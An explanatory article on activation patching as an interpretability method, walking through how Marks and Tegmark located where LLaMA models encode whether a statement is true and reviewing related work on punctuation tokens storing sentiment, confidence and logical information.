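# Using activation patching to locate where language models judge a statement true or false

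## What is activation patching, and how can it find where a model judges truth?

Activation patching is an experimental method for studying how a neural network produces its output. A researcher runs a language model on one text and stores the intermediate values it computes, then runs it on a second text and overwrites one value with its stored counterpart. If the output changes, the overwritten value carried information that the output depends on. Other names for the technique include causal tracing and interchange intervention.

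Language models sometimes output falsehoods even though they seem to have the right information, and their text alone does not show when this happens. To study how a model judges truth, a researcher has it label a true statement and a nearly identical false one as TRUE or FALSE, and swaps internal values between the two runs. If swapping the values at one location flips the label, that location held information the label depends on. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used this method on short statements about cities to decide where inside the model to look for a representation of truth.

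The idea comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of treatments. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches, for which patients take aspirin, which then acts on the disease as well. Causal mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its effect through the aspirin. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) applied this method to language models, with individual neurons and attention heads in the role of the aspirin. Models are easier to study this way than patients, because a researcher can rerun a model on the same sentence with any change but can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

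*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) then used the method to map where a model recalls facts. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", corrupted the subject's name with random noise, and restored one internal value at a time to see which ones brought "Seattle" back. Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the value at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points.

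### How a transformer reads a statement

Today's large language models are nearly all transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. "Rome is in Italy." might make five tokens, the fifth being the full stop. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors up through a stack of layers. No layer replaces a vector outright. Each one reads it and adds something to it, and this running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Its value at one position after one layer is a hidden state. In the notation of Meng and colleagues, the hidden state at token *i* after layer *l* is

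$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where *a* is what the layer's attention adds and *m* is what its feed-forward part adds.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. At every position, a head scores the tokens up to that point for relevance, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens to the vector at the current position. The feed-forward layer (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes the heads as routers of information and the feed-forward layers as something close to a memory, in which a pattern in the vector triggers the retrieval of stored knowledge.

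A mask stops attention heads from attending to later tokens, because the model is trained to predict the next token and seeing it would give the answer away. Nothing the model computes at "Rome" can therefore depend on a later "Italy", so "Italy" is the first position where the model can compare the city with the country. The model computes its next token from the last position alone, after the last layer. The information that decides between TRUE and FALSE must therefore get from the words of the statement to that position, and only attention can move it there.

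### A patching experiment, step by step

The experiment starts with a matched pair of prompts, which differ as little as possible except in the property under study. An invented example is "Rome is in Italy. This statement is:" and "Oslo is in Italy. This statement is:". Real prompts usually open with a couple of labelled statements so that the model continues with TRUE or FALSE. The two prompts need the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. Changing the city instead of the country also keeps the word "Italy" and the full stop identical in both prompts, so any difference in their hidden states between the runs must have come from the city through attention.

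The choice of prompt pair determines what the experiment can detect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in values from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that handle the landmark. Patching in values from an Italian version locates the parts that process the language, and may not affect how the model recalls the fact. The comparison does not detect anything the two prompts share, such as being in English or about a place.

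With the pair in hand, the procedure is mechanical:

1. Run the model on the true statement and store the hidden state at every position after every layer. This is the donor run.
2. Run the model on the false statement and record its output. This is the recipient run.
3. Run the false statement again, and at one chosen layer and position overwrite the hidden state with the donor's. Let the model compute everything downstream as usual.
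4. Record how far the output has moved towards the donor's.
5. Repeat for every layer and position, and plot the results as a grid, with the tokens along one side, the layers along the other, and colour for the size of the effect.

For a model with 40 layers and a prompt of 40 tokens, the grid has 40 × 40 = 1,600 cells. Each cell needs a separate run, so one pair takes 1,600 runs and a hundred pairs take 160,000.

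Patching a hidden state is also coarse, because the state contains everything the model has added at that position so far. The same procedure works on the output of a single feed-forward layer, attention head or neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda advise patching the residual stream (the hidden states) first, then smaller components at the layers and positions where that had an effect.

### Measuring the effect

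The usual yardstick for statements is the log-probability difference, log P(TRUE) minus log P(FALSE) for the model's next token. It is zero when the two words are equally likely, positive when the model leans towards TRUE and negative when it leans towards FALSE. To compare patches across prompts, researchers rescale it into a normalized effect:

$$\text{normalized effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{recipient}}{\text{donor} - \text{recipient}}$$

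In an invented example, the recipient run, on the false statement, gives a logit difference (TRUE minus FALSE) of −3, which makes FALSE about 20 times as likely as TRUE. The donor run gives +4, which makes TRUE about 55 times as likely as FALSE. After a patch at the full stop, the recipient gives +2.6. The patch has moved the output 5.6 of the 7 points between the two runs, a normalized effect of 0.8. An effect of 0 means that the patch did not change the output, and 1 means that it fully reproduced the donor's preference. The effect can exceed 1 if a patch overshoots the donor's output, or fall below 0 if it pushes the output away from the donor's. Zhang and Nanda (2023) normalize this way in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, as do Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) in *Test, then Route*, which studies the newer Gemma-3 and Qwen3 models.

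The log-probability difference is a better measure here than the probability of TRUE, because each layer adds to the residual stream and those additions show up roughly as additions to the log-probability difference, but not to the probability. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a word's score can raise its probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. In the invented example, if the model puts all its probability on the two words, the patch raises TRUE from about 5% to 93%, compared with 98% in the donor run. Measured by probability, the effect would be 0.95 instead of 0.8, so the patch would seem to reproduce nearly all of the difference between the two runs.

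The log-probability difference also has a weakness that matters for TRUE and FALSE. A patch that merely damages the model, so that it no longer prefers either word, brings the difference to 0. If the recipient's difference is −3 and the donor's is +4, that patch scores 3/7, or 0.43, even though it carried over no information about truth. Looking at the two probabilities separately helps to detect this. Thavarasa and Sukumar count a changed answer as a flip only if the two candidate answers together still hold at least 30% of the probability. They also exclude every item for which the model gets a donor prompt wrong, since such a donor has no correct answer to pass on.

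### Reading the grid

We can predict parts of the grid before running the experiment. Positions before the changed word have identical hidden states in both runs, so patching them does nothing. Patching the changed word before the first layer is the same as swapping the prompt, so it scores 1. After the last layer, only a patch at the final position can matter, and it also scores 1. The rest of the grid shows the path by which the difference between Rome and Oslo becomes a difference between TRUE and FALSE. That path could run straight from the city to the final position, or it could pass through other positions first. Marks and Tegmark found that it passes through the end of the statement, at its last word and the full stop.

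Patching a position usually matters only within a certain range of layers. In earlier layers the information has not yet arrived, and in later layers attention heads have already copied it elsewhere, so overwriting the original makes no difference. Thavarasa and Sukumar observed this with prompts containing a rule, "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", eight worked examples and a new number. In Gemma-3-4B, patching the position of the new number changed the answer most often around layers 14 and 15, in 83% and 75% of cases, and hardly ever by layer 20. By layers 21 and 22, the last token of the prompt carried the result.

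They could also tell whether a patch carried a truth value or an answer word. In an ordinary pair of true and false statements, the two change together, so a successful patch may have carried either. Their design separates them by adding donors in which the rule is reversed, so that a number above 5 calls for "cat" instead of "dog". Suppose the recipient has the normal rule, the donor has the reversed rule, and both have a number above 5. The condition is true in both, but the answers differ. If the patch carries the truth of the condition, the recipient should still answer "dog", and if it carries the answer word, the output should switch to "cat". On English prompts in Gemma-3-4B, patches at layers 20 to 22 carried the truth value, leaving "dog" in place every time, while patches at layer 23 carried the answer word, producing "cat" 99% of the time.

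### True into false, false into true

The experiment can run in either direction. Copying values from the true statement's run into the false one shows which values are sufficient to produce the answer TRUE when nothing else in the false run is replaced. Copying from the false run into the true one shows which values are necessary for TRUE, because replacing them removes that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call these directions denoising and noising, for experiments in which one prompt is intact and the other corrupted. Neither statement in a true/false pair is corrupted in that sense, so it is clearer to say which run the values are copied from.

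It is tempting to treat the two as mirror images, and they are not. Take two components, A and B, each of which signals a match on the true statement and a mismatch on the false one, and patch A alone. What happens depends on how the model combines them:

| How the model combines A and B | A copied from true run into false run | A copied from false run into true run |
|---|---|---|
| TRUE only if A **and** B signal a match | Answer stays FALSE | Answer becomes FALSE |
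| TRUE if A **or** B signals a match | Answer becomes TRUE | Answer stays TRUE |

In the first row, a researcher who only patches activations from true statements into false ones would conclude that A plays no part. In the second, a researcher who only patches in the other direction would make the same mistake. In real models, components that depend on one another in series behave like the AND case, and heads that duplicate each other's work behave like the OR case. Real models also have backup heads, which take over when an earlier head fails. In one experiment that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups replaced about 70% of the original head's contribution, so removing that head had a visible effect, but a much smaller one than it would have had without them.

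Experiments on true and false statements do give lopsided results. In a related experiment on LLaMA-2-70B, Marks and Tegmark shifted hidden states along a truth direction, which separates true statements from false ones, instead of copying the states from a donor. With one such direction, the normalized effect was 0.55 from false to true and 0.99 from true to false. They calculated the effect from probabilities, which flatten out near 0 and 1, so part of the gap may come from the scale.

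A successful patch shows that a value is sufficient only within the surrounding prompt. A value copied onto the full stop can produce TRUE because the rest of the recipient prompt still asks for a verdict and offers the two labels. The value also depends on the donor run's earlier computation, so it may restore the answer even if the model worked that answer out earlier.

### How patching differs from probing and ablation

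Probing is an older technique that tests whether a model's hidden states contain particular information. A researcher trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on those states, for instance to predict from the vector at the full stop whether the statement was true. A good score shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Vig and colleagues wanted a causal method because, as they note, a representation may contain information by coincidence, without affecting what the model does.

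Ablation also intervenes on the model, by setting a component's contribution to zero or to its average over many texts. If the output suffers, the component mattered for something, but not necessarily for judging truth. A hidden state at the full stop also records that a sentence has ended and that the text is in English, and erasing that information may break the answer. Patching from a matched pair changes only what differs between the two statements. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) also reports the argument that zeros and averages push the model into states that no real text would produce, whereas a value from another input is at least one that the model computes.

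Ablation is still useful. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts a circuit (a set of components that together produce a behaviour) as well established when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples not used to find the circuit. It also recommends patching unrelated states as a control.

### Path patching and attribution patching

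Ordinary patching lets a change spread to everything downstream, so it can be unclear which components pass information to which others. If patching a head at the full stop changes the verdict, the head may write something that the model reads directly at the final position, or it may feed a second head that does the writing. Path patching separates these cases by changing only the connection between a chosen sender and a chosen receiver. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used it to trace how GPT-2 small picks the right name to finish sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The method first inserts the donor's value at the sender, holds the other attention heads at their original values, and records what the receiver computes. It then reruns the original prompt with only the receiver set to the recorded value. Any change in the output must have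 come through that one connection, because the frozen heads could not relay anything. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) developed the idea into a general formal method.

The extra work can be necessary. Zhang and Nanda tried to recover the same name-finishing circuit by patching whole heads one at a time, using matched prompts and measuring the difference in scores between the two names. They detected only one of the three heads that copy the right name to the output.

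Attribution patching is a shortcut for the opposite problem, too many candidates. It estimates every patch at once from the slope of the output:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (\text{donor value} - \text{recipient value}) \cdot \text{gradient}$$

The gradient measures how fast the log-probability difference changes as each internal value changes. A single backward pass through the recipient run computes it for all of them. With the stored donor values, a researcher can estimate the whole 1,600-cell grid after two forward runs and one backward pass. The estimate assumes that the model responds linearly. It sometimes fails badly, as both *AtP* (2024) and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) document, so researchers usually use it to shortlist components and then run actual patches on those.

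## What did the first patching experiment on true and false statements find?

Marks and Tegmark ran LLaMA-2-13B on a true statement and a false one, then copied single hidden states from the true statement's run into the false statement's run. This pushed the verdict towards TRUE at three places: the name of the city in the statement, the statement's last word and full stop, and the last token of the prompt. They proposed that the hidden states at the end of the statement store whether it is true, and they took most of the paper's later measurements there. The paper came out in October 2023 and appeared at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in 2024. LLaMA-2-13B, which Meta released in 2023 with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers, is small and old by current standards.

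### The prompt and the swap

The prompt contains three statements in the same format. The first two are examples that show the model which labels to use. One places Tokyo in Japan and is labeled TRUE, and the other places Hanoi in Poland and is labeled FALSE. The third reads "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and the model has to supply the label.

The donor prompt is the same text with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the third statement true.

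Marks and Tegmark copied hidden states from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one at a time, for each position and after each layer. Each time, they recorded the difference between the log probabilities of TRUE and FALSE. Their heat map starts at the city's name because the two prompts are identical up to that point.

A pair like this is useful only if the model can tell that Toronto is in Canada and Chicago is not. Marks and Tegmark wrote their own datasets partly for that reason. The Chicago statement follows the template of their *cities* dataset, which has 1,496 statements, one true and one false for each city. They kept cities of more than 500,000 people in widely recognized countries, and dropped city-states and any city that shared its name with another on the list. For the false statements, they drew wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true ones,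 so a statement that ends in "China" is about as likely to be true as false.

They also wanted statements with only one reading. Marks said in an interview with the software company Arize AI that earlier datasets contained items such as a claim that footballs are spherical, which he thought someone had labelled false with American football in mind. He left out places like Taiwan, because a statement that a city is not in Taiwan could be about the city's location or about whether Taiwan is a country. A second dataset had 354 Spanish words with right or wrong English translations. Marks, who speaks Spanish, read through it and deleted words with several acceptable translations.

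### Three groups of influential hidden states

Marks and Tegmark labelled the groups (a), (b) and (c), in the order in which they appear in the prompt.

**Group (a)** consists of the states at the city's name. Patching here must have an effect in the earliest layers, and the effect ends once attention heads have copied information about the city to later positions. Marks and Tegmark concluded that these states probably encode which city the statement is about.

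The hidden states on the city's name can't encode whether the statement is true, because the model has not yet reached "Canada". The hidden state on "Toronto" would be the same if the sentence went on to place the city in Japan. Copying it into the Chicago prompt produces a true statement only because "is in Canada" follows. If the recipient prompt had placed Chicago in Japan, the same patch should leave the answer at FALSE. An effect at the city's name therefore shows that the answer depends on the city, which we knew from the design of the pair.

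**Group (c)** lies on the colon that ends the prompt, in the later layers. Patching here is also certain to have an effect, at least after the last layer. To see what these states contain, Marks and Tegmark applied the model's decoder head to them directly. The decoder head normally turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Here, the highest scores went to tokens such as "true", "True" and "TRUE". These states already encode the answer as a word, so patching them copies an answer that the model has finished working out.

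**Group (b)** is on "Canada" and the full stop after it, and the experiment's design did not guarantee that this group would appear. Both tokens are the same in the two prompts, so a patch there can only carry information that attention has brought from the city's name. If the patch changes the model's verdict, the model must use that information later.

The information moves from the city's name to the end of the statement, and from there to the end of the prompt. The intermediate step isn't strictly necessary, because an attention head at the colon can attend directly to "Toronto" and "Canada", and the remaining layers could compare the two there. If the model worked that way, patching "Canada" or the full stop would have no effect, and the grid would contain only groups (a) and (c). The words in between, such as "is" and "in" inside the statement and "This statement is" after it, fall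 outside all three groups.

### What the patch measured and what the authors inferred

Patching a hidden state in group (b), on a token common to both prompts, can move the model's answer from FALSE towards TRUE. Marks and Tegmark hypothesize that these states represent the truth of the statement, because they influence whether the model answers TRUE or FALSE and sit at the end of the statement, where information about the whole statement can first be combined.

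The model's state at the last word can contain information about the whole statement, but the position alone does not show that it does. Copying a state that contained only the fact that the city is in Canada would also shift the verdict, if a later layer compared that fact with the country named.

The patch can't settle this because it replaces the entire hidden state, which in LLaMA-2-13B is a vector of 5,120 numbers. That vector may differ between the runs in anything the model has recorded about Toronto and Chicago.

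There is direct evidence that the hidden state at the full stop encodes more than whether the statement is true. Marks and Tegmark published an interactive companion to the paper that plots hidden states taken at the full stop from the older LLaMA-13B. For statements of the form "x is larger than y", one axis separates true from false, and another seems to follow the size of the gap between the two numbers, which has no bearing on whether the comparison is true. For statements that join two claims about cities, the cases in which both halves name the same country form a separate cluster.

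To narrow the claim, Marks and Tegmark then shifted the group (b) states along a single truth direction instead of replacing them entirely, and this also changed the model's true-or-false answer.

### An earlier version of the experiment

The first version of the paper, from October 2023, used a different prompt. Comparing the two prompts shows why it matters which word is changed.

| | First version (2023) | COLM version (2024) |
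|---|---|---|
| Main model | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-2-13B |
| False statement | The Spanish word "uno" means "floor" | Chicago is in Canada |
| Donor's word | "one" for "floor" | "Toronto" for "Chicago" |
| Where the changed word stands | At the end of the statement | Before the country |
| Measure | P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) | log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) |
| Last layer of group (b) | 13 | 15 |

In the Spanish prompt, the changed word, "floor" or "one", is the last word of the statement. The model has already read "uno" by then, so it has the information it needs to judge the translation at that word. Marks and Tegmark took the early group on that word to be the model's representation of the word itself. This is plausible for the lowest layers, but the experiment can't rule out that some of those states already contain a judgement. The Chicago prompt avoids this problem because the model reads the city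 before the country. The group on the city's name is also several tokens away from the group at the end of the statement, whereas the two groups are next to each other in the Spanish prompt.

The end-of-statement group appeared with both prompts, which is some evidence that it is not specific to geography. In the first version of the paper, it covered layers 7 to 13 of LLaMA-13B and layers 8 to 14 of LLaMA-2-13B. In the COLM version, it ends at layer 15 in LLaMA-2-13B. The difference may come from the new prompt or from where Marks and Tegmark drew the boundary on a heat map. They give no numerical cut-off, so the layer numbers are best read as approximate.

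### Choosing where to read the truth of a statement

Marks and Tegmark ran the patching experiment to choose which hidden state to study. The rest of their paper plots hidden states and trains probes on them, which required one vector per statement. With 40 layers and several tokens in each statement, there were hundreds to choose from. They took the hidden state at the latest layer of group (b), which in LLaMA-2-13B is layer 15 on the full stop. In the first version of the paper, they reasoned that the state furthest along within the group is likely to carry the richest representation of truth.

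The exact layer mattered little, as the paper reports the same qualitative results over a broad band of middle layers. The plots fit the patching grid, since in LLaMA-2-13B true and false statements look mixed together in the early layers and separate quickly in the early-middle ones. Statements that combine two claims separate later (in LLaMA-13B, about four layers after simple statements about cities), so a site towards the upper end of the group also suits them.

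The choice of token mattered more. Group (b) includes both the last word and the full stop, and patching either can affect the verdict, but the last word was a worse place to read from. Marks and Tegmark plotted the states with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The leading directions separated true statements from false ones when the states came from the full stop, but sometimes separated statements by their last word when the states came from that word. Statements ending in "China", for example, formed their own cluster whether or not they were true.

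Layers add to the residual stream without erasing what is already there, so at layer 15 the state on "China" still contains a good deal of information about the word itself, whether the statement is a true one about Beijing or a false one about Baghdad. At the full stop, every statement starts from the same vector, so any differences between statements there come from attention. China and India are also the two most common countries in the dataset, which makes a cluster for China easy to see.

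Patching avoids this problem because both runs have "Canada" in the same place, so the word's own contribution cancels out. Training a probe means comparing statements that end in different words, so a position can matter causally and still be an awkward place to train one.

The patching grid comes from a prompt with two labelled examples and a request for a verdict, but Marks and Tegmark's plots and probes use hidden states from the statements alone. Their released code produces these states for any chosen layers and datasets. True and false statements still separate at the full stop, which suggests that the site carries over and that the model registers something close to truth even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. This separation doesn't show that the model uses that information in plain text, because the patching experiment only tested the prompt that requests a verdict.

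More recent work gives some indirect support for reading from the middle layers. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma compared the vectors that encode truth with and without added context in four models. The two were roughly orthogonal, and so largely unrelated, in early layers and converged in middle ones. A layer 3 site chosen with one prompt might therefore tell us little about another prompt. Layer 15 of 40 is a safer choice, though they studied the effect of context generally and did not test this prompt.

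### Limits of the experiment

Marks and Tegmark patched only whole hidden states, so the grid does not show which attention heads moved the information, or whether few or many heads did so. It also can't show at which step the model compares the city with the country.

The donor was always the true statement and the recipient the false one. Patching only in that direction can miss states that are necessary for TRUE but not sufficient. Patching one state at a time can also understate effects. A patch on the full stop leaves "Canada" with its state from the false run, so if the model reads both, neither patch alone will show their full effect. Each heat map shows a single example prompt. The pattern may well be typical of statements about cities, but one pair can't show how much it varies from city to city.

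The simple statement "Toronto is in Canada" is true, widely believed, and a more likely sentence than "Chicago is in Canada", so a patch between the two carries all three differences at once. Marks and Tegmark use other evidence to separate truth from likelihood. For example, LLaMA-13B continues "China is not a country in" with "Asia", which is likely but false. They don't claim to separate truth from common belief. Marks called this the biggest limitation of the work, because people know whether each statement in the datasets is true, so the model may be tracking what most people think.

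They also used only declarative statements, and did not count a question followed by an answer as true or false. Results from one setting may not carry over to the other. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) studied the activations behind models' correct and incorrect answers to questions, and concluded that such patterns transfer poorly between tasks.

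All the models were from Meta's LLaMA series. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, information also gathered on the full stop. In the 70-billion-parameter version, this happened for statements about cities but not for Spanish translations.

In every prompt, "This statement is:" follows the statement, and the model sees two examples of that pattern before the third statement. At the full stop after "Canada", it can therefore predict that a request for a verdict comes next. Marks and Tegmark did not try putting the request before the statement, so the grid doesn't show whether the model gathers the information at that full stop because the statement has ended or because it predicts the request.

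## Why would truth be recorded at the end of a statement?

Part of the reason is that no position before a statement's last word has access to the whole claim. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, give this as their reason for training probes on the final token, which is a full stop in all of their statements.

That doesn't explain why information collects in the group (b) states, at "Canada" and the full stop, when the model could make the whole comparison later, at the colon.

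The usual explanation is that a full stop is a convenient place to store information about the sentence. The vector on "Canada" has to hold information about Canada, which later tokens may need. A full stop has little content of its own beyond marking the end of a sentence. Attention heads can write a summary of the sentence there, so every later token can read one position instead of finding the right words and combining them again. BERT, a language model from 2018, has a special token designed for this purpose. If full stops play a similar role in models like LLaMA, that role must have come from training rather than design.

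That argument only shows that the arrangement would be convenient. We still need evidence that models work this way, and the first good evidence came from research on sentiment rather than truth.

### Sentiment on commas and full stops

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied how small GPT-2 and Pythia models, with at most 2.8 billion parameters, represent whether a text is positive or negative. As the researchers expected, the final token read sentiment directly from words like "hates", but it also read sentiment from commas, full stops and some neutral nouns. They called this use of neutral tokens the summarization motif.

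The main test used short stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. Both are invited to a gala, and the prompt ends with something like "John feels very". The test measured the difference between the model's scores for "excited" and "nervous". In Pythia-2.8b, the smallest model that could do the task, a set of attention heads attended mainly to the comma after the phrase about John's taste in parties, and less to the words in the phrase itself.

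To find out how much the comma contributed, Tigges and colleagues patched in values from a story with the opposite preference, such as "John loves parties," for "John hates parties,". An ordinary patch would be hard to interpret here, because the attention heads might respond to a changed comma by looking elsewhere. So they froze the attention patterns. Each head read from the same positions with the same weights as before, and only the content it found there changed. This gave three results:

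| What they patched | Change in the score difference |
|---|---|
| The whole phrase, including the comma | −75% |
| The words before the comma, with the commas unchanged | −38% |
| The commas alone | −37% |

The two parts add up to the whole and are nearly equal, so about half of the information the heads used about John's feelings came from a punctuation mark.

In a second experiment, Tigges and colleagues ended each preference phrase with a full stop and inserted irrelevant text after it, for example about a red hat and a bicycle. They then divided the effect of patching the full stops by the effect of patching the phrases. This ratio rose with the length of the filler, from 0.29 with none to 0.63 with 10 tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. With 22 tokens, patching the full stops had a larger effect than patching the phrases. This is what we'd expect if the model stores information at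 punctuation marks for later use. But the ratio can rise because the full stops matter more or because the phrases matter less, and we can't separate these effects using the published figures. Tigges and colleagues call the result a first step.

It's also odd that the full stops started at 0.29 when the commas in the first experiment were about level with the words. The stories differ slightly in wording, so the share of information on punctuation seems to depend a lot on details of the prompt.

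Both experiments used templates, so the researchers also tried real film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They kept reviews that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They then removed the sentiment direction, which is the direction in the space of hidden states that separates positive from negative. Removing it from every token at every layer reduced accuracy by 38 points, and removing it only from the commas reduced accuracy by 18 points. Removing random directions from all tokens had almost no effect.

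"Nearly half" depends on the measure. Removing sentiment everywhere cut the score difference between the two labels by 71%, while removing it only from the commas cut it by 18%, a quarter as much. Neither baseline compares commas with an equal number of ordinary words. The commas clearly matter in real text, but it is less clear how much more they matter than other words.

The models also stored summaries on tokens other than punctuation. In GPT-2 small, on prompts of the form "I thought this movie was great, I loved it. Conclusion: This movie is", two attention heads wrote a summary onto the second "movie". In Pythia, heads wrote to the repeated name and to "feels". All these tokens come after the relevant words and close to where the model uses the information. It may help if a token has little meaning of its own, but this doesn't seem to be required.

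These sentiment results also may not extend to truth. The word "hates" is negative by itself, so a comma can hold a copy of sentiment that was already present. No single word in "Chicago is in Canada" is false, so a model would have to work out that the statement is false before storing that verdict at the full stop. The sentiment experiments don't show models storing anything they had to work out in that way.

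### A judgement on a line break

Newer work on confidence comes closer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model works out its confidence in an answer only when it has to state it, or as soon as the answer is complete, storing the result for later. Their main model was Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a trivia question and the model's own answer, then a line break, and later a colon after which the model named a confidence level.

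They first replaced the embeddings of the answer tokens with averages. The model could no longer judge its answer, and its stated confidence fell to the lowest level. Then they restored single hidden states from the intact run. Restoring the state at the line break after the answer brought back part of the confidence, with the largest effect at layer 25. Restoring the state at the colon brought back nearly all of it, but only after layer 30. So the information was at the line break before it reached the colon.

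Restoring the activation at the token right after the line break had no effect. That token can also attend to the whole answer, so access to the complete text is not enough to make a position store the truth judgment.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the line break holds a judgement or just facts about the answer, a question the Toronto patch left open for the full stop. They replaced the state on the line break with one from an unrelated donor question, which the model had answered with high or low confidence. Low-confidence donors lowered the stated confidence and high-confidence donors raised it, beyond the disruption from donors whose confidence matched the recipient's. This effect peaked at layer 26. If the state held only facts about the donor question, it should have disrupted the output in the same way whatever the donor's confidence.

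The recovery from the line break was only partial, and the researchers think stored confidence may be one of several overlapping mechanisms. A model's confidence in its own answer also differs from a judgement of someone else's statement. Still, the stored confidence is a judgement about a whole question and answer, so it can't be copied from a single word.

Not every model uses line breaks like this. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) patched models as they wrote rhyming couplets and found that Gemma-3-27B moved information about the rhyme to the line break, while Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B kept reading it from the last word of the line.

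### What happens without the punctuation

If a model stores information on punctuation, deleting the punctuation should lower its performance. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (*LLM-Microscope*, 2025) removed commas, articles and other minor tokens from the input text, and models did worse on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on BABILong-4k, a test of reading long texts. The drop is consistent with storage on punctuation, but it would also occur if the edited text were harder to read.

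Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, intervened on the hidden states instead. They trained three small models on small logic puzzles from the RuleTaker dataset until each got at least 93% right. A typical prompt is "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", and the answer is True, False or Unknown. They then ran two tests at every layer. The necessity test set the hidden states on full stops and question marks to zero, and if accuracy collapsed, the model needed those states. The sufficiency test kept those states and set all the others to zero, and if accuracy stayed high, the punctuation states alone contained enough information to answer.

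| Model | Parameters | Layers where punctuation was sufficient | Layers where it was both sufficient and necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 7 to 11 | Five of twelve |
| DeepSeek | 1.3 billion | First and last | The first only |
| Gemma | 2 billion | 12, 15 and 17 | None |

Much of the GPT-2 result's apparent strength comes from the question mark, which was enough when kept alone in each of the last five layers. In the example prompt, the question mark is also the last token. If the model reads its answer from that token, the late layers will pass this test whatever role punctuation plays.

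In GPT-2, the full stops were necessary in layers 0 to 4, but not sufficient there. At layer 7, the full stops alone were enough to answer. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that around this layer the information passes from the full stops to the question mark. That fits with the full stops storing information that later tokens read. Setting a state to zero is a crude intervention, though, and it produced one puzzling result. At layer 4, keeping only the question mark gave high accuracy, but accuracy fell as the researchers kept more of the other words alongside it, with the full stops still at zero. Extra information shouldn't hurt if the question mark already holds the answer. They describe the other tokens as "diluting" the question mark, but this does little to explain the drop.

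They also ran a patching test closer to the one on cities. They copied the hidden state on the first full stop from one puzzle into another, for example from "Ben is purple." into a prompt that begins "Dave is nice.", and then asked whether Ben is purple. If the model answers as though it had read about Ben, the copied hidden state must have contained that fact. In GPT-2 this worked best at layer 4. In DeepSeek, the patch produced the answer that fits the first puzzle about 60% of the time at layer 4 and about 20% of the time at most layers before and after it. In Gemma it had almost no effect at any layer.

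A small Gemma model doesn't seem to depend on full stops in this task, even though the much larger Gemma 3 27B stores confidence on a line break. The researchers suggest that their three models may differ because of how much text each can take in, with GPT-2 taking in the least and Gemma the most. But they list 16,000 tokens for DeepSeek and 8,000 for Gemma, which contradicts this order. The difference may also come from training. They retrained all of GPT-2's parameters but made only small adjustments to the other two models, so GPT-2 could more easily learn a method that suits these puzzles.

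### Why a truth mark would help a model predict text

Storage explains where a verdict could go, but not why a model that only learned to predict the next token would produce one, particularly when nobody asks for it. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose the Truth Co-occurrence Hypothesis, which is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that claims the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to go on to claim that the Earth is flat, so a model that recognizes the first claim as false can better predict the second.

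To check it on real text, they used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event certainly happened or certainly did not. About 2.1% of the events were marked as certainly not having happened ("certain-false"). Both events in a pair from the same article were certain-false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance.

This support is weaker than it sounds, because these labels record how the article presents an event. An article that correctly reports that a planned strike did not take place contains a certain-false event but no false statement. Denials cluster in the news data. Lies or errors may well cluster too, but testing that would need different data.

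The rest of the paper shows what would follow if the hypothesis were true. Ravfogel and colleagues built an artificial language in which every text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. Each subject has one correct attribute, just as France has one capital, Paris. With probability ρ, both attributes in a text are correct. Otherwise, both are random. The model can therefore use the first pair to predict whether the second attribute will match what it has memorized.

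The advantage of knowing this has an exact size. When there are very many possible attributes, a model that knows whether the text is a true one saves, on its prediction of the last token,

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits, compared with a model that doesn't. This is the uncertainty in a single yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability ρ. The saving is largest, one full bit, when half the texts are true. When 99% are true it is only about 0.08 bits, but training still rewards it.

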